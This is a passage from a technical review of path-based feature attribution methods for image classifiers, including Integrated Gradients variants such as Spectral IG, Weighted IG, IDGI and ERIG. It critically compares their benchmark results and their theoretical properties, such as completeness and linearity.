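The table shows how this works when a pixel's products follow a normal distribution. The scores leave out $\lambda$.

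| The pixel's effect | Mean product | Standard deviation | Absolute value of the mean | Average of kept products | Average of absolute products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady support | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Erratic, no net effect | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Erratic opposition | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 1.17 |
| Steady opposition | −1 | 0.1 | 1 | Almost never any | 1.00 |

Recalibration ranks the pixel with no net effect first, and ranks a pixel with an erratic negative effect above one with a steady positive effect. As with SPI-P's probability scores, instability raises a feature's rank. Using more gradient evaluations makes the estimates of these averages more precise but doesn't bring the averages closer to the means.

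Recalibration can distort the effect of debt, or hide it from the user, in the model that scores loan applicants by income minus debt. Suppose an applicant has a debt of 1, and the references have debts of 0 and 2. The applicant's debt counts for −1 compared with the first reference and +1 compared with the second. The average is 0, because the debt is typical for this group. Recalibration keeps only the favourable comparison and gives debt a score of +1. If both references had no debt, recalibration would leave debt out of the explanation.

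For IG-SG, the consequences are even clearer in a linear model with weights $w_i$. As shown earlier, a reference with noise $\varepsilon$ gives feature $i$ an attribution of $-w_i\varepsilon_i$, and these average to zero. Filtering whole references keeps only the positive half, whose average is

$$|w_i|\;\mathbb{E}|\varepsilon_i| \approx 0.80\,\sigma\,|w_i| ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The recalibrated map is therefore the absolute gradient on a different scale. The improvement over the original IG-SG may be genuine, because the original map is pure sampling noise in this case. But recalibration, like AGI, then measures sensitivity and not contribution.

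Reversing the sign of the model gives the same map, because $|{-w_i}| = |w_i|$. If a classifier had two classes whose scores were negatives of each other, both classes would get the same explanation. Recalibration also violates linearity, which requires the attributions to change sign when the model does.

#### Completeness and the missing path

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recalibration risks violating completeness. With a single reference, the whole-reference filter violates completeness whenever it removes a non-zero attribution. In the earlier example of $F = x_1 - x_2$ with reference (0,0) and input (2,1), every path gives the attributions (2, −1), which sum to 1, the rise in the output. If $x_2$ gets zero because its attribution fails the test, the attributions sum to 2.

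The same example contradicts the claim of a non-linear path, because no path gives (2, 0). The points that recalibration keeps still lie on the original straight lines. Each feature keeps a different set of these points, often from different references. Nothing joins them into a curve, so the proof of completeness doesn't apply.

A genuine reference could produce positive attributions here. It would need a lower $x_1$ and a higher $x_2$ than the input, as (0, 2) has. The attributions from that reference are (2, 1), and their sum of 3 equals the rise in the output from −2 to 1. This reference is close to the description of a desired reference, but recalibration never constructs it.

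### Sign filtering as a rival explanation

The gains on DiffID and DiffROAR could arise because valid points represent absence better, or because filtering stops positive and negative credits from cancelling. When the model is very sensitive to a pixel, that pixel often has large products of both signs, which nearly cancel in a plain average. If such pixels tend to lie on the object, any score that prevents the cancellation will rank them higher, whether or not it selects better points.

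The paper's comparison with absolute values doesn't settle this, because Yang and colleagues took the absolute value of each finished attribution, after its products had cancelled. For the products 0.4, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, this gives 0.06. Taking the absolute value of each product before averaging gives 0.22, nearly the same as the recalibrated score of 0.23. The second method keeps every point, including those that recalibration treats as invalid.

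Results for plain gradients show how much the handling of signs can affect a metric. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, scored signed and absolute gradients on three datasets and two networks. Taking absolute values raised the average insertion score from 0.244 to 0.346 and the deletion score from 0.254 to 0.280, so insertion minus deletion rose from −0.01 to 0.07. The maps also became less specific to the class, as the similarity between the map for the true class and the map for a random other class rose from 0.48 to 0.56. Measuring this similarity would be a good test of recalibration, which Kavak and Wachinger didn't include among their 15 methods.

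A later test by the same lead author is encouraging but has the same gap. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses networks with a backdoor, meaning they were trained to predict a chosen wrong class whenever an image contains a certain pattern. A good map of that prediction should highlight the pattern. The benchmark measures how much of the pattern the top-ranked pixels cover, and how often the wrong prediction persists after those pixels are restored from the clean image.

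Recalibration with whole references improved IG-SG, IG-Uniform, AGI and Local Path Integration on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a traffic-sign dataset. This is better evidence than DiffID alone, because the location of the relevant pixels is known. But the pattern is designed to raise the score of the explained class, so ignoring evidence against that class barely hurts a method's results. The test also compared the recalibrated attributions only with the original signed ones.

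The benefit of recalibration shrank as the average pixel value of the dataset fell, which fits the rival explanation. In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues found that the benefit of absolute values for path methods shrank in the same way. Recalibration and absolute values may therefore both work by preventing or undoing the effects of mixed signs. This is weak evidence, because there were only three datasets and they also differ in image size and number of classes.

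Two controls with the same budget would distinguish between the explanations. One would average the absolute values of all the products, which keeps recalibration's handling of signs but drops the selection of valid points. Like recalibration, it should give zero to any pixel without a positive product. It should also use the same weights along the line as the version of recalibration it is compared with.

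The other control would instead build a desired reference and filter nothing. It would start from the input, take small steps along the negative gradient of the class score, and credit each feature with its contribution to the fall in the output. As noted for Geodesic IG, contributions don't cancel on a path parallel to the gradient, so with small enough steps no feature gets a negative attribution. This is a real curved path and would keep completeness relative to its endpoint, but it would favour features with steep gradients.

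Kavak and Wachinger used this kind of design to test paths from generative models. They straightened each path without moving its endpoints, then shuffled the references between images, and finally replaced them with plain noise, so each comparison isolated one change. If recalibration tied with the average of absolute products, that would mean selecting valid points adds nothing measurable. If the average did much worse than recalibration and the downhill path matched it, the desired reference would be the better explanation.

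## Whether the gains hold across tests

A method that explains models better than IG should still outperform it when researchers change the test, the reference, the network or the dataset. Few papers vary all four, so checking this usually means comparing results from several studies.

### Local Path Integration

In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested Local Path Integration on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Each path method used 20 gradient evaluations. IG and AGI used them all on one path, while Expected Gradients and Local Path Integration divided them among 20 references. The table gives the area under each curve, with the output measured relative to its original value.

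| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Path Integration | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.547 | 0.257 |
| AGI | 0.484 | 0.184 | 0.531 | 0.278 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.526 | 0.259 |
| IG | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.489 | 0.425 |
| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.487 | 0.175 |
| Random ranking | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.356 |

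Local Path Integration has the best insertion score on both networks. On deletion, it beats Expected Gradients by only 0.005 and 0.002, so taking references from the input's neighbourhood helped mainly with insertion. On ResNet-34, the plain gradient clearly beats Local Path Integration on deletion and also leads on insertion minus deletion, by 0.312 to 0.290. This contradicts Yang and colleagues' claim that their method consistently outperforms all others. The ResNet-34 deletion scores may include a copying error, though, since IG's 0.425 is worse than random and identical to its insertion score on VGG-16.

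Local Path Integration also scored higher with 5 references than Expected Gradients did with 20. Images from one neighbourhood probably differ less than random training images do, so averaging over a few of them gives a less noisy result. Comparing the two methods with hundreds of references would show whether using a neighbourhood has any other benefit.

AGI led IG in this comparison, but IG scored higher when Kim and colleagues tested both methods on VGG-16 and ImageNet in 2026, with a DiffID of 0.240 against AGI's 0.226. They gave IG 200 steps and ran AGI with ten false classes instead of one, so the new settings may explain part of the reversal.

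### Weighting references by a masking test

Some references give much better maps than others, but Expected Gradients treats them all alike. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, proposed giving more weight to references whose maps do well on a masking test. For each input, Weighted IG does the following:

1. Compute an IG map from each reference.
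2. Mask pixels in the order of that map, highest attribution first, until the output falls to half its original value. Record the number of masked pixels, $D_k$.
3. Average the maps with weights proportional to $1/D_k$.

If three references need 100, 200 and 400 masked pixels, their weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. (The printed definition of $D_k$ takes the minimum over all possible sets of pixels, which would give every reference the same weight. The algorithm uses each map's own ranking instead. It finds $D_k$ by binary search, although the printed pseudocode moves the search in the wrong direction.)

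Tran and colleagues used six references: a black image, a white image, the input's median colour, the average colour of its corners, and two images of uniform noise. The method they call Expected Gradients averages equally over the same six and uses no training examples. They scored both methods on deletion and on overlap, the share of top-ranked pixels that lie inside a hand-drawn outline of the object.

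| Network | Deletion, equal weights | Deletion, Weighted IG | Improvement | Overlap, equal weights | Overlap, Weighted IG | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.084 | 0.064 | 24% | 0.418 | 0.462 | 11% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.021 | 0.014 | 30% | 0.414 | 0.459 | 11% |
| ResNet50 | 0.044 | 0.029 | 34% | 0.390 | 0.448 | 15% |
| ResNet101 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 36% | 0.391 | 0.463 | 19% |
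| VGG16 | 0.035 | 0.027 | 23% | 0.423 | 0.488 | 15% |
| VGG19 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 25% | 0.427 | 0.459 | 7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.132 | 0.106 | 19% | 0.387 | 0.409 | 6% |

The deletion results are close to circular, because $D_k$ is the point at which a map's own deletion curve reaches half its starting height. If a curve starts at 1, never rises and reaches 1/2 after a fraction $d$ of the pixels have been deleted, the area under it lies between $d/2$ and $(1+d)/2$. Favouring maps with a small $d therefore favours maps with good deletion scores, so an improvement is unsurprising. It isn't guaranteed, because the test scores the weighted average of the maps rather than each map separately.

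The overlap results are better evidence because the weights don't use the outlines. They also hold on all seven networks. But overlap measures whether a map highlights the object, and the model may rely on other parts of the image. Tran and colleagues also used only images that the network classified correctly. Nine of their 14 comparisons would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. The deletion gains look larger than the overlap gains when given as percentages, partly because deletion scores are close to zero. On average, deletion fell by 0.015 and overlap rose by 0.048.

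Most of the benefit may come from ignoring a few bad references. When Tran and colleagues dropped every reference whose weight was below a quarter of the average, the scores hardly changed. Weighted IG also stayed ahead on both tests whether they stopped masking at 30% or 70% of the original output.

The method also worked on two object detectors, but less evenly. On 80 images, deletion improved by 17% and overlap by 2% for RetinaNet, while deletion improved by 11% and overlap by 16% for RT-DETR.

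Tran and colleagues prove that weights of this kind increase the expected share of positive attribution on relevant features. They assume that references with a smaller $D_k$ already place a larger share there on average, so the proof adds little to the assumption. They tested the assumption using object outlines in place of the relevant features, which are unknown, and found the expected trend on all seven networks, with small exceptions for VGG.

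Weighted IG takes 5.7 times as long as the equal average. In that time, the equal average could use about 34 references instead of six. A comparison with equal running time would show whether selecting references is better than adding more.

### Choosing references to suit the metric

*BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) uses the metric to choose the map. The method learns which of five kinds of reference tends to score well on a given metric: constant values, blurred copies, uniform noise, Gaussian noise around the input, or training examples. To explain an image, it draws eight references, computes a map from each and keeps the map that scores best on that metric.

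On ResNet101, this gave an insertion score of 0.512 and a deletion score of 0.112, compared with 0.399 and 0.135 for IG. A second version, which keeps adapting to each image, did slightly better. Both versions beat every other method on all eight metrics and all five networks.

If a test chooses a map and scores it by the same metric, a higher score can't show that the explanations are more faithful. Suppose eight maps are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise. The highest-scoring map will, on average, score 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, even though it is no better than the others. A fairer test would choose the map by one metric and score it by another.

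BEE also uses the activations of the network's last convolutional layer (or its attention matrices, in a transformer) instead of pixels, then enlarges the map to the size of the image. The longer version, *BEE* (2024), tests this change separately from the choice of references. With adaptive references on the input pixels, the method did worse on most metrics than ordinary IG on the last layer, but it came close to the full method on deletion. Much of BEE's lead on deletion therefore seems to come from the choice of references, while using the last layer seems to explain much of its lead on the other metrics.

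The preferred reference depends heavily on the metric. Gaussian noise around the activations produced the best-scoring map in 41% of cases for insertion but only 19% for deletion. Uniform noise did so in 26% of cases for insertion and 51% for deletion, and training examples, the references used in Expected Gradients, in 11% and 2%. Two papers that each compare references on a different one of these metrics could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

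### Random paths

In 2023, Jeon and colleagues tested Stick-breaking Path Integration (SPI) with insertion and deletion on ImageNet and with ROAR on CIFAR-10. The table shows their results for ResNet-18. The ROAR columns give accuracy after retraining with 10% or 90% of the pixels removed.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | ROAR, 10% | ROAR, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.114 | 0.050 | 52.8% | 24.9% |
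| Guided Backpropagation | 0.124 | 0.145 | 67.5% | 52.7% |
| IG | 0.158 | 0.038 | 39.7% | 15.7% |
| FullGrad | 0.448 | 0.131 | 67.5% | 14.8% |
| Guided IG | 0.185 | 0.020 | 38.9% | 15.7% |
| SPI | 0.515 | 0.018 | 31.0% | 10.9% |

SPI leads on all three tests. It also leads on insertion and deletion for VGG-16 and Inception V3, so the result holds across these networks and tests. The size of the lead varies a lot, though. SPI's insertion score is almost three times Guided IG's, but their deletion scores differ by only 0.002.

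FullGrad shows why one test isn't enough. It comes second on insertion but second to last on deletion. On ROAR, it ties for last when 10% of the pixels are removed but comes second when 90% are removed. Its maps may highlight the general area of the object without ranking the pixels within it well.

SPI's lead is harder to interpret because Jeon and colleagues don't state how many paths they averaged. If they used 50 paths with as many steps on each as IG, SPI used 50 times as many gradient evaluations as IG. They may also have tuned $\alpha$, which controls how far the paths stray from the straight line, on the same insertion and deletion tests. In ROAR, they didn't compare SPI with a random ranking or a blurred IG map, so some of its lead there could come from smoother maps.

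Nor do the larger comparisons from 2026 settle the matter. Kim and colleagues describe SPI but don't test it.

### Curved paths and their references

Kim and colleagues compared Spectral IG with nine other methods on three datasets and three networks. It had the best DiffID score in seven of the nine dataset-network combinations. On ImageNet they also used ROAD, which fills in removed pixels smoothly. Their ROAD score is the output after removing the least important pixels minus the output after removing the most important ones, so higher is better, as with DiffID.

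| Method | DiffID, ResNet-18 | ROAD, ResNet-18 | DiffID, VGG-16 | ROAD, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 0.151 | 0.240 | 0.207 |
| Enhanced IG | 0.150 | 0.144 | 0.233 | 0.188 |
| Manifold IG | 0.160 | 0.150 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| AGI | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.226 | 0.171 |
| IG² | 0.182 | 0.142 | 0.305 | 0.244 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.196 |
| SAMP | 0.288 | 0.120 | 0.281 | 0.105 |
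| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.252 | 0.326 | 0.277 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.267 | 0.374 | 0.301 |

Spectral IG and Blur IG stay ahead of the other methods on both DiffID and ROAD. SAMP beats IG easily on DiffID but scores well below it on ROAD, and the same happens on Inception V3. SAMP's search resembles the insertion half of DiffID, which may explain why its lead depends on the test. Guided IG also scores below IG on ROAD for VGG-16, as does IG² for ResNet-18.

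Manifold IG and Enhanced IG use a trained autoencoder to keep the path near realistic images, but they score about the same as IG on both tests.

#### Changing the reference

The paper's most informative experiment is a smaller one that used 500 ImageNet images and ResNet-18. Kim and colleagues tested three paths from three references and measured DiffID.

| Reference | IG | Guided IG | Spectral IG |
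|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Mean colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy of the input | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

Most of the spectral path's advantage over IG disappears with a better reference. Replacing the straight path with the spectral one raises the score by 0.189 with a black reference but by only 0.010 with a blurred one. Changing the reference from black to blurred while keeping the straight path raises the score by 0.147. With the mean-colour image as the reference, Guided IG scores higher than the spectral path.

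A likely reason is that both changes address the same weakness. On the straight path from black, IG adds up gradients from dim images that contain every edge and texture of the photograph. Spectral IG adds most of the fine detail late, and a blurred reference already contains the broad structure, so either change leaves little of the path for such images. Kim and colleagues reasonably present the small variation in Spectral IG's scores as robustness to the reference, but by the same figures, a user can get most of the benefit with a blurred reference and a straight path.

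This also affects how we read Blur IG's results. Its path starts from a nearly uniform patch of the image's average colour, whereas IG in the main comparison starts from black. Giving IG a mean-colour reference raises its score from 0.156 to 0.272, compared with 0.312 for Blur IG. More than two thirds of Blur IG's lead could therefore come from its reference.

#### Changing the data

Spectral IG's lead over IG also depends on the dataset. On VGG-16, the lead was 0.133 for ImageNet and 0.127 for photographs of pets, but only 0.005 for flowers. IG² and AGI had DiffID scores below 0.02 for flowers on ResNet-18, barely better than a random ranking, although both had beaten IG on ImageNet with the same type of network.

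Spectral IG's advantage disappears on text. On one film-review model, its DiffID at the default setting was 0.155, compared with 0.228 for IG. Spectral IG was slightly ahead of IG in only one text experiment, and there gradient times input, which needs only one gradient evaluation, beat both.

#### What produces the gain

DiffID averaged 0.41 for Spectral IG, 0.39 for Blur IG and 0.29 for IG across all nine combinations of image dataset and network. Kim and colleagues also tried other ways of adding coarse structure before detail. Paths based on wavelets and on a Laplacian pyramid, two standard ways of separating an image into levels of detail, scored 0.33 and 0.35. A path based on the cosine transform used in JPEG compression scored 0.27, slightly below IG, so going from coarse to fine is not enough by itself to improve on IG.

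Spectral IG's score fell to 0.31 when the patterns entered the image abruptly instead of gradually. The abrupt version is the closest to the theorem about optimal reconstruction, so the theorem doesn't explain the method's success. Part of the fall could be numerical error, since abrupt changes are hard to integrate with 200 steps.

Some routine choices matter as much as the choice of path. Computing the attributions for logits instead of probabilities lowered Spectral IG's DiffID by 0.129 on average, more than its average lead over IG. Raising the overlap parameter from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered its score on pets with ResNet-18 from 0.521 to 0.363, below IG's 0.379.

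#### Retraining and localisation

In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, Spectral IG had the smallest area under the accuracy curve of all the methods compared. A model retrained without the half of the pixels that Spectral IG ranked highest was about 30% accurate. Jeon and colleagues got 21% with ordinary IG after removing the same fraction of pixels on the same dataset, so absolute ROAR figures from different studies are not comparable.

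Kim and colleagues also measured how well the maps located the main object. In the pointing game, which checks whether the highest attribution falls on the object, Spectral IG succeeded on 67% of images and IG on 58%. Spectral IG's maps also overlapped most with outlines drawn by SAM 2, a segmentation model. Overlap with bounding boxes differed much less between methods, averaging 0.497 for AGI, 0.492 for Spectral IG, 0.482 for gradient times input and 0.481 for IG. The paper describes Spectral IG as best by this measure on two of the three networks, but in its own figures AGI is best on two.

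### The same paths in other studies

Blur IG and Guided IG appear in several comparisons, so readers can check whether their advantage over IG holds up. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) includes one of these comparisons. The table shows insertion scores on ImageNet.

| Study | Network | IG | Guided IG | Blur IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
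| Jeon and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 0.158 | 0.185 | not tested |
| Kim and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 0.256 | 0.314 | 0.350 |
| Barkan and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 0.399 | 0.379 | 0.360 |
| Myana and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 0.395 | 0.381 | 0.310 |

The order of IG and the two curved paths reverses between the two studies of ResNet-18 and the two of ResNet-101. Deletion scores follow the same pattern, with IG worst of the three in Kim and colleagues' test and best in both tests on ResNet-101. Network size can explain at most part of this, because IG beat both curved paths on all three convolutional networks that Barkan and colleagues tested but lost to both on all three of Kim and colleagues' networks on ImageNet. In Myana and colleagues' study, IG had the best insertion score of the three methods on three of six networks.

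The studies also run the test and the methods differently, so their conflicting results don't show which study is right. Given this conflict, testing a curved path on a few networks with one protocol isn't enough to establish an improvement.

The results for these two curved paths are less favourable on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds assembled from separate parts, such as beaks and wings. A program can remove one part cleanly, so the test can measure how much the model's output depends on each part. Myana and colleagues compared this with the importance each method gave to the parts. On ResNet-50, the average rank correlation was 0.18 for IG, −0.12 for Blur IG and −0.13 for Guided IG. IG also did better on VGG16, but on a vision transformer the curved paths were slightly ahead, at 0.34 and 0.33 compared with 0.30 for IG.

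Another test checks whether the map gives more importance to the parts typical of a different class when the user asks about that class. On ResNet-50, IG passed 98% of these checks, Guided IG 78% and Blur IG 49%, which is about what guessing would achieve. Blur IG may do poorly because it tends to highlight outlines, and a bird's outline stays the same whichever class the user asks about.

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Myana and colleagues tested Geodesic IG or FRInGe, so these two methods lack the same independent check.

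### Changing how each step gives credit

Two other methods keep the straight path and the single reference but change how each step distributes credit. IDGI (Important Direction Gradient Integration), which Ruo Yang, Binghui Wang and Mustafa Bilgic introduced in 2023, divides each change in the output in proportion to the squared gradients:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{g_{k,i}^2}{\sum_j g_{k,j}^2}\,\delta_k ,$$

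where $g_{k,i}$ is the partial derivative for feature $i$ at step $k$ and $\delta_k$ is the change in output during that step. Completeness holds by construction, and a pixel that matches the reference can receive credit. But all features get credit of the same sign at any one step. For $F = x_1 - x_2$ with reference (0,0) and input (2,1), IG gives (2, −1) and IDGI gives (1/2, 1/2). A loan applicant's debt would appear to have raised the score as much as income did.

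IDGI has had more outside testing than most of these methods. Singhi and Kumari's 2024 paper, which found the instability in Guided IG's maps, was a reproduction study of IDGI. Myana and colleagues later ran IDGI on six ImageNet networks. It beat IG in insertion and deletion tests on all six, but IG did better on ResNet-101 in a third test, which tracks accuracy as a blurred image regains detail. IDGI's advantage in ranking pixels therefore seems to hold fairly well across networks.

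Tran and colleagues tested whether IDGI also benefits from several references.

| Version of IDGI | Deletion | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| One reference | 0.0695 | 0.532 |
| Six references, equal weights | 0.0526 | 0.612 |
| Six references, weighted | 0.0501 | 0.620 |

Equal averaging accounts for 87% of the improvement in deletion and 91% of the improvement in overlap, so the weights add little. Adding IG and six equally weighted references to SmoothGrad improved deletion from 0.080 to 0.024 but raised overlap only from 0.482 to 0.485. Weighting the references then raised overlap to 0.519. Weighting beat equal averaging in all these comparisons, but how much it helped varied greatly with the method and the test.

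#### A method that is both best and worst at finding objects

Using one reference, IDGI has an overlap of 0.532, higher than the 0.455 Weighted IG gets using six references. But in Myana and colleagues' localisation test, IDGI had the worst overlap with object outlines on all six networks. On ResNet-101 it scored 0.021, compared with 0.078 for IG.

The two tests use the maps differently. Tran and colleagues take the top-ranked pixels, whatever their scores. Myana and colleagues scale each map to lie between 0 and 1, then keep the pixels above a series of thresholds. Suppose an object covers four pixels with scores of 100, 2, 2 and 2, and all other pixels score zero. The ranking is perfect, but even a threshold of 0.05 keeps only one of the four pixels, so the overlap is 1/4. IDGI concentrates its credit in a few very large values, which hurts it on the threshold test without affecting the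 ranking.

#### Entropy-Regularized IG

Myana and colleagues designed Entropy-Regularized IG (ERIG) to spread the credit more evenly. It replaces IDGI's weights with

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)} .$$

A large temperature $\tau$ makes the weights nearly equal, while a small one gives most of the credit to the features with the steepest gradients. The default is 3. The weights are the most even possible for a given average squared gradient.

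The change has the serious side effect of giving credit to features that the model ignores, because $\exp(0) = 1$. For a model that outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, the gradient is (1, 0). With $\tau = 3$, the weights are 0.58 and 0.42, so 42% of the credit goes to a feature with no effect. ERIG therefore violates the dummy property, which all the ordinary path methods satisfy.

When the squared gradients are small compared with $\tau$, the weights are approximately

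$$w_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{g_i^2 - \overline{g^2}}{\tau}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $\overline{g^2}$ is the mean squared gradient. Each feature then gets the same basic credit plus a small correction based on its squared gradient. This would explain the results well. ERIG and IDGI both favour features with large squared gradients, so their rankings should be similar, and their scores on tests of ranking are indeed close on most networks. MobileNetV4 is an exception, with insertion scores of 0.412 for ERIG and 0.283 for IDGI.

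The map itself should be nearly constant, which would make it extremely stable. On ResNet-101, ERIG's max-sensitivity was 0.00009, compared with 0.01 for IDGI and 0.69 for IG. Myana and colleagues report that ERIG is about 47 times as stable as the next-best method on average across 11 networks. Smaller attributions can account for part of such a lead. A measure that corrects for size still favoured ERIG on all six ImageNet networks. On ResNet-101, ERIG scored 1.07 and the next-best method 12.5, where lower is better. But on a vision transformer trained on images of pets, ERIG came last by the same measure.

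ERIG also had the best overlap with object outlines on all six ImageNet networks, with 0.162 on ResNet-101. Scaling the map between 0 and 1 removes the constant part, so equal credit alone does not explain this gain. The gain depends on using thresholds instead of ranks. SmoothGrad came second on five of the six networks by the same measure, although it had the worst insertion score on all of them.

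#### Twelve references for one method

Myana and colleagues tested ERIG with 12 references on two networks. Single-colour reference images gave similar rankings and localisation, but other references had opposite effects on the two networks.

| Network and reference | Insertion | Overlap with object outlines |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, black | 0.591 | 0.132 |
| EVA-02, uniform noise | 0.618 | 0.091 |
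| EVA-02, Gaussian noise | 0.612 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-101, black | 0.489 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-101, uniform noise | 0.455 | 0.166 |
| ResNet-101, Gaussian noise | 0.457 | 0.158 |

Using uniform noise as the reference improves insertion and worsens localisation on EVA-02, a vision transformer, but does the reverse on ResNet-101. The better reference therefore depends on both the network and the test, and a reference chosen on one network could make the maps worse on the other.

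The ranking of methods can change with the reference, even when all the methods share it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, Spectral IG led when the shared reference was a black image, and Guided IG led when it was a mean-colour one. Myana and colleagues therefore can't conclude, as they do, that their comparisons with other methods hold because all the methods share the same reference. To show that ERIG's lead is robust, they would have to run the competing methods from the other references too.

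### Whether averaging or curving escapes the impossibility result

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear attributions can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Averaging over a fixed set of references keeps both properties, with completeness measured against the model's average output on those references. Spectral IG, whose path doesn't depend on the model, also keeps both properties, so the theorem applies to both methods.

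A model with one feature shows why. Take

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = x - 4x\left(x - \tfrac12\right)(x - 1).$$

Both functions equal 0 at $x = 0$, 1/2 at $x = 1/2$, and 1 at $x = 1$. But at the input $x = 1$, $f$ has slope 1 and $g$ has slope −1, so a slight increase in the feature raises $f$ and lowers $g$. With reference 0, the attribution is 1 for both functions by completeness, whatever the path. Averaging over the references 0 and 1/2 gives 3/4 for both. Because the attributions are equal, a user can't tell from them which way the output will move.

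Adding more references doesn't help, because you can always construct another pair of functions that agree at every reference and at the input but have opposite slopes at the input. The theorem doesn't directly cover methods such as Guided IG, IDGI and ERIG, because they aren't linear. But the example still applies to them, because it uses only completeness, which they satisfy.

High scores on deletion or ROAR are compatible with this result. The theorem shows that attributions can fail for some models in a rich class, while the tests measure how they do on particular trained networks, where they may work much better. But the theorem also means that a good average score can't guarantee a correct answer about a new model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users state exactly what they want to know and then query the model directly. In the example, evaluating the model at $x = 1.01$ is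 enough to tell $f$ from $g$.
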